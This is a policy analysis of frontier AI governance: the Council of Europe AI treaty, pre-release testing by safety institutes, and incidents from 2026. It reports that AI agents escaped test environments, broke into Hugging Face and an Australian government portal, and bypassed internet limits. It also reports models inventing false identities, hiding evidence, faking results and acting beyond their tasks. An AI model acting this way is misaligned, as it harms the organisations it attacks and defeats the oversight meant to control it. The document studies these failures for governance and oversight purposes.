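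No article of the treaty mentions frontier models, dangerous capabilities or computing power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) looked for rules on general-purpose AI, meaning models usable for many different tasks. Eight of the twenty jurisdictions had negotiated or signed the treaty, but doing so gave none of them an obligation specific to such models. Article 16 comes closest, with its testing requirement and a duty to consider whether certain uses of AI, such as a form of surveillance, need a moratorium or ban. That duty concerns uses rather than models, and a state could meet it by considering a ban and deciding against one.

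Article 25 may be more useful because it requires parties to exchange information, as appropriate, about significant risks, including those that arise in research and in the private sector. The research exemption does not affect this duty. If the American government joined and learned of an alarming laboratory result, other parties could reasonably expect to hear about it. But Article 25 does not require the government to collect such results from companies.

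### How the parties would check on each other

A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the governments that have joined, would oversee compliance. Each party must report to the Conference within two years of joining and periodically after that (Council of Europe, 2024). The reports must cover what the party has done about private companies as well as public authorities. The Conference can recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty, hold public hearings and help settle disputes, but it cannot fine a state or send inspectors to a company. Parties that disagree must negotiate or find another peaceful way to settle the dispute.

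Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian analysis of why ratification has stalled, says the Conference could gradually develop shared expectations, although it would be neither a court nor a sanctioning authority. A government might find it embarrassing to report twice in a row that it relies on pledges companies have not kept. The Conference would know about broken pledges only if a government, journalist or campaign group had found them.

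The treaty leaves any compulsory power to national bodies. Article 26 could lead a parliament to give a regulator the right to demand a developer's records, if the parliament had decided to give developers duties for the regulator to oversee.

### A broken safety framework

Suppose the treaty is in force and the United States has joined it, choosing to take "other appropriate measures". In its declaration, the United States lists existing consumer law and the companies' voluntary commitments as those measures. A developer in San Francisco has promised in its safety framework not to release a model that gives significant help with biological weapons unless certain safeguards are in place. It then releases such a model without those safeguards.

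The developer has not breached the treaty, because a company cannot be a party to it. The treaty probably covers the release, since the model is now available and a biological attack would threaten the right to life. The United States therefore has to address the risk. It could plausibly do so by asking the company to explain itself and add the safeguards. The treaty would not specifically oblige it to have the model withdrawn, fine the company or obtain the test results. The articles on remedies and risk management would not cover the developer either, because the United States had chosen not to apply them to private companies.

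The American government would later describe its general approach in its report to the Conference, and the Conference might or might not ask about individual cases. Norway could raise the matter there, and the Conference could recommend stricter measures. If the United States refused, Norway could keep negotiating. A victim in a European country might be able to complain to the European Court of Human Rights that her own government had failed to protect her. But that right comes from the European Convention on Human Rights of 1950, which the United States cannot join because it is not a member of the Council of Europe.

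If the developer had broken its promise earlier, for example by continuing to train a model that had crossed a threshold, the research exemption would probably have excluded the case from the treaty.

The result would be only somewhat better if the United States had made Norway's choice. The country would then need measures on risk management and remedies that covered companies. But the treaty does not mention safety frameworks, so breaking the promise would still be unlawful only if American law made it so. The option for private companies dominated the negotiations, but removing it would not have added rules about frontier AI to the treaty.

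### One ratification out of five

The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. In October 2026 Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories: the EU, 15 member states, and Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified. It did so on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), after the European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (dnoticias.pt, *Parlamento Europeu aprova assinatura de acordo sobre inteligência artificial*). The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so three member states must still ratify. If enough states ratified in mid-December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

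The United States signed the treaty under President Biden on the day it opened for signature. It has neither ratified the treaty nor declared how it would treat private companies, and the Trump administration's opposition to global governance of AI makes ratification unlikely. Even if it joined, it could use the one reservation the treaty allows, which is for countries with federal systems. The federal government would then carry out the treaty at the federal level, but on matters that belong to the states, it would only have to inform them of the provisions and encourage them to act.

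Countries that did not take part in the negotiations, such as Chile and China, cannot sign. They can join only after the treaty enters into force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of its parties.

Portfolio suggests practical reasons for the delay, such as parliamentary votes and legal reviews, as well as a political one. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis it reports, calls the treaty "expressive hard law" because it is binding in form but so far mainly a way for governments to show support for human rights. Governments get much of the credit when they sign, while ratification would start the Conference's scrutiny of them. The delay alone is weak evidence for this political explanation. The Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime convention needed the same number of ratifications and took more than two and a half years to enter into force, and the United States later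 joined it. But the practical reasons are less convincing for the AI treaty, because a state that can comply through existing laws and voluntary measures has little to prepare.

### Whether later protocols could fill the gaps

Defenders of the treaty can say that critics are judging it as a finished agreement when it is only a starting point. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer written before the negotiations, explains that a framework convention sets out broad principles and that its parties can agree on more detailed protocols later. The treaty's preamble provides for "further instruments" on specific issues. Hoxtell also argues that the compromises made the treaty more adaptable and opened it to more countries, though they will probably limit its effect.

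The Council of Europe does not have to wait for its Conference of the Parties before it drafts something stricter on AI. The best precedent is the pair of treaties protecting the ozone layer. In 1985 governments adopted a framework convention in Vienna that limited no chemicals. Two years later, before that convention had entered into force, they agreed on binding limits in the Montreal Protocol.

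The Council of Europe's follow-up work so far has focused on other matters. HUDERIA, a method for assessing AI's risks to human rights, supports the treaty but is voluntary (Pasqua). The Parliamentary Assembly's equality committee has called for stronger regulation of AI to protect women and girls from discrimination and violence (PACE). This is a serious problem and well within the treaty's subject, but it has little to do with dangerous capabilities. The Council also signed an AI cooperation agreement with Microsoft (Daws, 2026, *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*), and that agreement depends on the company's consent.

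The most ambitious proposal came from the European Parliament, an EU institution. Its members backed a resolution calling for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. Such an agreement would be closer to a rule for frontier developers, but the resolution requests a new agreement and is not a draft protocol to the Council of Europe's treaty.

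Politics is a bigger obstacle than procedure. The United States, then a leading producer of ozone-depleting chemicals, supported limits on them in 1987. But a European protocol on training or dangerous capabilities would leave most frontier developers under the laws of a home state that had not agreed to it.

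## National AI safety institutes and their access to unreleased models

Government safety institutes in Britain and the United States examine AI models before their release. The Council of Europe's treaty gives no official the right to do this, and the institutes come closer than any treaty or declaration to one of the eight powers, access to unreleased models. But they have this access only because developers agree to it, and in September 2026 Britain found that it could lose that access at short notice.

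### Two institutes, five names

Britain created a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 with an initial £100 million, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. Parliament passed no law to set it up. The institute is a research organisation inside the government, at first in the technology department and since July 2026 in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It has no power to impose decisions on companies or governments, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CEPA.

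In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted it to concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. Observers took this to mean that it would not work on bias or free speech. The institute still covered the risk that people lose control of AI. In a letter to Parliament about the institute, Kyle wrote that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them.

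The American institute also dates from November 2023. The Biden administration set it up by executive action within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. In June 2025, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the institute would become the "pro-innovation, pro-science" Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In October 2026 it was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to match President Trump's preferred term for AI.

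The US centre's purpose changed more than its British counterpart's. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. But it is also industry's main point of contact in the government, and its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". If Britain considered making tests compulsory, the US centre, its closest technical partner, might have to argue against this.

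The US centre receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*. That implies a British budget of about $80 million a year. Most of the other institutes are smaller.

| Country | Institute founded | Budget or staff |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | November 2023 | About $80 million a year |
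| United States | November 2023 | $10 million a year |
| Japan | February 2024 | About 23 staff |
| Singapore | May 2024, from an existing centre | S$10 million a year |
| Canada | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| South Korea | November 2024 | 10 to 20 billion won a year and at least 30 staff, as planned |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |

These sums are small beside what a frontier developer spends on computing. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). At that rate, it spends the British institute's yearly budget in about three and a half hours and the US centre's in less than half an hour. This comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because Alphabet's figure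 includes buildings and chips that serve its customers, and testing a model takes far less computing power than training one. But the institutes also recruit from the same small group of researchers as the developers.

The US centre has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on particular AI systems. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff now report informally to a White House office. The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, and a White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

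Critics of the move fear that political appointees will soften or bury findings that the industry dislikes, while others hope that being close to the president will bring the centre more money. The centre still makes some of its work public. On 24 November it asked for comments on draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the extra ability a model gives its user, for example in making a weapon. But guidance on how to test models does not show how a particular company's model performed, which was what Congress had asked about.

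### From an agreement to a release

Outside testing of a model before its release starts with a voluntary agreement with the company. By February 2026 the British institute had access agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 5 May the US centre, CAISI, announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier partnerships. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased.

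Developers also benefit from giving safety institutes access to their models. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes work meant both to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers strengthen their systems. A company gets a skilled team to attack its safeguards before criminals do. AISI also argues that state testers can use national security information in their evaluations. A private testing firm would rarely have such information, for example on the methods of a hostile intelligence service.

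In the United States, the National Security Agency (NSA) is partly responsible for deciding which models to test, under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order requires officials to develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models", and a developer can ask whether a model still in development qualifies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump AI Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) suggests that these assessments may build on the US centre's existing evaluations. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

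The form of access matters as much as the choice of model. CAISI says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. If a tester asks an ordinary released model how to make a pathogen more infectious and it refuses, the tester learns that the refusal works but not how much help the model could give without safeguards. Testing a version with the safeguards off measures that capability, which is a better guide to what would happen if someone stole the model or found a way round its filters. Testers also need the version with safeguards, to measure how well they work.

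A developer takes a risk when it hands over a model without safeguards. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, sets out a matrix of types of access and their risks, with measures to reduce those risks. The American agreements allow testing in classified facilities, which should help prevent leaks.

The government has little time to test unreleased models. Under the June order, developers can give it access for up to 30 days before they share a covered model with other trusted partners. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered two days would still be within the framework. A short test can prove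 that a model has a dangerous capability, but a short test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that the model is safe in that respect.

The public often learns little about these arrangements. The June order makes access subject to nondisclosure requirements, and the framework that officials wrote under it is confidential. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), more than two dozen groups, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that rules known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. In Britain, the chair of a House of Commons committee protested in a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that the AI Security Institute had taken almost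 two months to answer a request to meet and had then offered a date when members were away.

After the test, the company decides whether to release the model. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains that the British institute passes its findings to the developers and does not approve or ban models. The American order states that its framework is not a mandatory licence or clearance. If testers found something alarming two days before a launch, they could warn the company and brief ministers but not postpone the launch.

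### What the tests found, and what companies did

In the clearest success, the British institute reportedly found several serious weaknesses in a model that could have helped someone develop biological weapons, and the developer fixed them before launch. Both sides gained, and the company did not have to give up the release.

Safeguards have improved in general, though the institute has still got past those of every system it has tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to "jailbreak" the more resistant model, meaning to trick it into answering. The figure applies only to those two models, and the report notes that safeguards vary considerably between models. The institute shares the vulnerabilities it finds with developers, so it probably deserves some credit for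 the improvement, but companies also test and repair their own safeguards.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder for a company to act on. The institute has built a simulated computer network in which a full attack takes 32 steps. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but three successes show that it can do the task. The simulation doesn't show how the model would fare against a company whose staff notice the attack and respond.

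Developers can't fix a model's ability to break into networks the way they would fix a faulty filter, because the same skill helps a network's owner find its vulnerabilities. They mostly have to decide who gets the model. Anthropic has limited its Mythos models to approved partners. This was costly, but the company had its own tests and had reasons to restrict the models whatever the institute found.

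In a later test of Mythos, according to Eastern Eye, researchers watched the model try to install malicious software, invent false identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and disguise the evidence. They stopped the test after about an hour. The institute said it had never before seen autonomy and deception emerge so clearly without explicit prompting.

The institute found a similar problem in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 28 September 2026 it reported that a pre-release version, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, had attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs without being asked to. The rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). These rates matter mainly for use inside OpenAI and for anyone who gains access to an unprotected copy. They do not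 apply to the product that customers use, which has the safeguards.

OpenAI began to release Astra on 3 September. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the model's full cyber capabilities. Again the company had its own reasons for these limits, since it had already placed Astra at the highest cyber risk level in its safety framework. OpenAI may have had the institute's results before the launch, but the public saw them 25 days after it, so customers could not learn from the institute on the day of release how often the model exceeds its instructions.

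### Joint tests by the international network

The network that grew out of the Seoul summit includes Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Kenya and the EU. In December 2025 it too dropped the word "safety" from its name, in favour of "measurement, evaluation and science", and Britain's institute became its coordinator.

In July 2025 the members ran a joint exercise on AI agents, focusing on cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information. They were studying the testing methods as much as the agents. An agent's score depends on which tools it has, how long it may work and who judges a half-finished task, so two institutes can test the same agent and get different results. Such exercises produce shared methods and a list of unsolved problems, but they don't produce a joint verdict on a company's next model or require any developer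 to change anything.

The Paris Call's signatories want a common evaluation framework, and the network is the obvious place to write one. Finlay considers the network one of the most tangible results of the summits, and compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without agreed crash tests. Regulators and rival carmakers can buy a car and test it. An institute can likewise test an open-weight model without asking the developer, as the US centre did with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. But to test an unreleased closed model at OpenAI or Anthropic, each institute needs the developer's permission.

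The British and American AI safety institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to AISI, but in September 2026 the US government did nearly the opposite.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House's request

Disputes about access began when the institutes did. Politico reported in April 2024 that many companies had not given the British institute their most advanced models before release. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that many were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common rules. Wanting common rules was fair, since two sets of tests for the same launch would mean extra work, but waiting for them delayed the tests.

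Outsiders still have difficulty finding out which companies give access on time. Google DeepMind let the institute test Gemini 3 before its release. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a parliamentary question from that January about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister replied that the government does not give a "running commentary" on testing. Confidentiality may make companies more willing to cooperate, but it also protects any company that does not, because outsiders cannot compare them.

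By June the government was willing to name two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), it told the House of Lords that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both before release.

Then, on 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, relaying a Financial Times report, describes this as the first time the institute had no part in pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic said this was because no organisation outside the United States had access. But Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the institute had tested Mythos 5, even though that model had also gone only to selected American organisations.

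A likely explanation emerged later in the month. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American officials had tested them. Politico first reported the request, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure its own systems before the companies shared such models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*).

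A model that finds software flaws quickly endangers anyone who has not yet repaired theirs, so a government has a serious reason to want to review it first. The claim that the policy is long-standing is harder to reconcile with Britain's early access to Mythos and Fable. Both can be true if American officials finished each review days before launch. In that case, Britain loses its early access whenever the American review runs late.

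Henry de Zoete, the British institute's director, played down the loss. He told a parliamentary committee that "trusted relationships" still enabled the institute to test models that are a jump in capability for the whole industry, and that it had tested GPT-6 Astra before release. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but he did not list the others. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* reports that the government had spent several weeks talking to Washington and the developers to keep its access.

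Narayan acknowledged that this access might not last. "When you're reliant on someone else's technology", he said, you have to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The institute needs the developer's consent and, in practice, that of the developer's home state. The American government can also compel developers to withhold models. Earlier in 2026 it blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, Business Standard reports.

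### Developers and testers both stopped

On 23 July 2026 Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations of its models. A week later it disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during misconfigured tests. It resumed the evaluations after several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic alone decided how long the pause would last. Stopping was sensible because continuing risked more intrusions, but it left outsiders with the least opportunity to examine the models' cyber skills just after the models had shown how dangerous those skills were.

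That August, the British institute reported that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, beyond what their task allowed. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations and promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring, and a review of how it designs its tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had made these changes by 1 October and could resume most of its evaluations. The incident gives companies a legitimate reason to be cautious about lending out unprotected models, even to a government. It is an argument for security standards that testers must meet, which could apply equally to voluntary and compulsory access.

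### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing before release also comes late. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators at this stage. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed embedding third-party evaluators in AI companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so whether or not others followed. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

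An embedded evaluator works inside the company over a long period instead of receiving a finished model for a few weeks. She could notice that a training run had gone wrong, or that staff had left an inconvenient result out of a report. Bank supervisors in several countries station examiners in the largest banks for similar reasons. Those examiners have legal authority to be there, and the bank cannot remove them.

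The value of the pledges will depend on terms the companies still control. An evaluator whom the company chooses and pays may worry about losing her contract. If she can report only to management, she is closer to an internal auditor than to an inspector. The pledges would be worth much more if she could take a serious concern to a government without asking permission, and if the company had to explain publicly why it had dismissed her. Competition helped here, because OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise within days, but if one of them withdrew, the other might follow.

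### Would a legal right of access cost the institutes their candour?

The British institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers, and there is a good case for that choice. A statute would have to define in advance which models a company must hand over, at what stage and with which safeguards turned off. Company lawyers would probably read the definition narrowly. Engineers who now explain informally why a model behaved strangely might answer only written questions, because a careless answer could lead to a fine. Voluntary agreements have already produced things that legislators might not have thought to ask for, such as tests of models that remain unreleased. The parties can also change these agreements quickly as the technology changes.

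The case of Mythos 5.1 casts doubt on this argument's assumption that good relations secure access. The institute says it was talking to Anthropic daily at the time, yet it did not get the model. Trust between testers and engineers could not settle the question because the White House wanted to decide it.

Depending on companies for access may also make an institute reluctant to criticise them, since one that publishes an embarrassing result could receive the next model later, or not at all. The UK government has another reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because it wants their help with public services. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* covers AI tools for citizens alongside research with the institute. There is little sign that this has deterred the British testers, who published an unflattering result on Astra within a month of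 its launch. The US centre has been quieter, but the companies may not be the cause, as OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Regulators in other industries can compel companies and still get candid information from them. Drug companies consult the US Food and Drug Administration early and at length, largely because it can refuse to approve their products. In aviation, the United States separates the agency that investigates accidents from the one that punishes airlines, so that people have less to fear from telling investigators what happened. A law on AI could copy this separation by giving the institute a right to test the most capable models for a fixed number of days, with safeguards off, and leaving penalties to another body. Anything beyond that minimum would still depend on companies' goodwill, as it does now.

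Such a law would make companies slightly less candid, but it would mainly affect those that give the institute late access or none, and change little for those that already give it what it needs. The stronger objection is that a British law might not work. If Parliament demanded a model and the US government forbade its export, an American company would almost certainly obey the US government. It could also launch in Britain later than elsewhere, or not at all. A right of access would be most effective in American law, but the June order keeps testing there voluntary. The European Commission already has a legal power to evaluate models, and the EU's market, which is much larger than Britain's, gives companies more reason to comply.

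## The 2026 intrusions by AI agents and who could respond

In the best-documented AI incident of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating in July escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Testing before release would have done little about this, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. Three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, another OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government portal. Models from Anthropic and Google also broke into outside organisations during tests. In most of these cases the developer could largely choose whom to tell and when.

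### When each party knew

The Hugging Face dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. Most of the Australian dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament. These dates are in Australian time, so the intrusion dated 19 June happened on 18 June US time. A dash marks a missing date.

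| Incident | Intrusion | Developer knew | Victim knew | A government knew | Public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July | By 21 July | Attack on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare statistics portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 11 September, from an email sent on 10 September | 11 September; prime minister's office about 19 September | By 24 September |
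| Anthropic models, three organisations | From April | By 30 July | — | By 30 July | 30 July |

OpenAI took seven to nine days to realise that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next day. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the intrusion. It emailed the agency concerned 83 days after the intrusion, at least 29 days after noticing it. The public learned of it about two weeks after that, when Health Tech World (*OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*, 2026) and other outlets reported it.

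Anthropic's models had breached the three organisations during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). At least three months therefore passed between the earliest evaluation and the disclosure.

Google's Gemini broke into the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report. bzh.life calls this the first known case of its kind, but one of Anthropic's cases may be older. There are probably many less serious cases. METR has documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents acted against users' intentions, escaped a test environment or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

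A rule giving developers 15 days to report would have made little difference to Hugging Face, which heard from OpenAI sooner than that. In the Australian case, the rule's effect would have depended on when the 15 days began. OpenAI would have missed the deadline by at least two weeks if the period ran from discovery. If it ran from the intrusion, the deadline would have passed on 4 July, before OpenAI knew that anything had happened.

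### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents earlier. In May, agents in its research environment began leaving messages for one another, which nobody had intended, and an internal team noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to agents in a cyber evaluation, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation could continue. A second alert, on 5 July, revealed that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, but by the next day agents had reached the internet by another route.

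Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed the warning signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes most of this, accepting that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response and that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not understand how significant the agents' messages were.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as an ordinary customer, whether its data was affected. OpenAI worked out its role only on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to replace some stolen credentials and learned that the company had already done so during its investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, OpenAI might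 have remained unaware of its role for longer.

A reporting rule could have prevented the attack only if it covered accidents inside the laboratory and had a much shorter deadline. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, if counted from the alert of 27 June, and a week after the attack ended if counted from the alert of 5 July. Even a report within 24 hours would have helped only if the officials who received it understood what it meant and could keep the evaluations from resuming.

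### An email to a public inbox

The Medicare intrusion did less damage. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent found a way into a portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's national health insurance system, Medicare. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*, the portal denied the agent access several times before it got in. The agent read non-public files and wrote to the server. The portal held aggregate statistics, not patients' records, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor.

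OpenAI found the incident in August while reviewing billions of past agent runs. Its security team then emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Nobody at Services Australia read the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

OpenAI had more direct contacts in the Australian government than a public inbox. Sam Altman had met the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, about a week before the government received formal notice, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. But the government was responsible for the agency's slow handling. A duty to report would need an office that reads the reports and has clear instructions on whom to call next.

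Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary committee on 6 October that the company delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That concern is reasonable, because first accounts of an intrusion are often wrong. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that OpenAI had to revise its account of the Hugging Face attack, for example by adding that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on other services. But a company can send a short warning first and correct it later, and the victim can start repairs in the meantime. Kwon now agrees that it is better to tell people early with partial information.

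### Who had the right to act

Some authorities could have acted in both cases, but mostly under general laws on crime, consumer protection and civil wrongs.

| Right | Hugging Face attack | Medicare intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| To be told | No federal AI regulator; California and the EU only if the incident met the definitions in their own rules | No AI regulator |
| To investigate | Police and prosecutors, if they suspected a crime; the Federal Trade Commission; Congress | Police, if they suspected a crime; parliament |
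| To order a halt | A court, if someone asked for an order and had legal grounds | An Australian court in principle, but one with little hold over a laboratory in the United States |
| To award compensation | A court, if Hugging Face sued and won | A court, if the government sued and won |

Anthropic and OpenAI both acknowledged the gap in the first row when they told Australia's parliament that reporting such incidents is currently at their discretion, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*.

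The other rights depend heavily on laws written for human intruders. The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, allows victims to sue and prosecutors to bring charges, but it generally requires that someone intended the unauthorised access. OpenAI says its agents' actions were unintended. A court might look at what staff knew after 5 July, or a victim might argue that the company was careless, which does not require intent. The outcome of such a case would be uncertain.

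Reports differ on whether the agent broke Australian law. HeadTopics reports that it broke no current law, while Arab 48's *اختراق نفّذه وكيل ذكاء اصطناعي يدفع أستراليا إلى تشديد قواعد السلامة* (2026), relaying the Associated Press, says this is unclear. The federal police did not open an investigation because they had received no formal report of a crime, although the victim, a government agency, could have made one.

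### The companies' own pauses

Only the developers could stop the agents within hours, and OpenAI did so once it understood what had happened. It began shutting down the evaluation while investigating the alert of 19 July, and blocked it completely on 20 July. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down the whole family of research models involved, although it found one more version running six days later. On 25 July it ended all training and use of the model mainly responsible.

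OpenAI's later pauses were broader. On 18 August it announced that it had suspended reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release (Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It started to release GPT-6 Astra six days after that run began.

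On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed a limit on internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

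Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations in July and also paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. Five months earlier, it had withdrawn its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate.

These decisions are better evidence of the companies' intentions than most of their pledges, because both firms gave up working time in a close race without any authority ordering them to. But each company also defined what its pause covered and decided when it was safe to restart. Outsiders would need to know what triggered OpenAI's September pause to judge whether the new safeguards fixed the problem, and the explanations of that pause conflict.

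### Outside investigators at OpenAI

OpenAI hired an outside security firm, CrowdStrike, to check its technical findings, and asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to study why the agents had behaved as they did. The resulting 91-page report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's own. AFP reported that day that nearly 700 agents had joined the attack.

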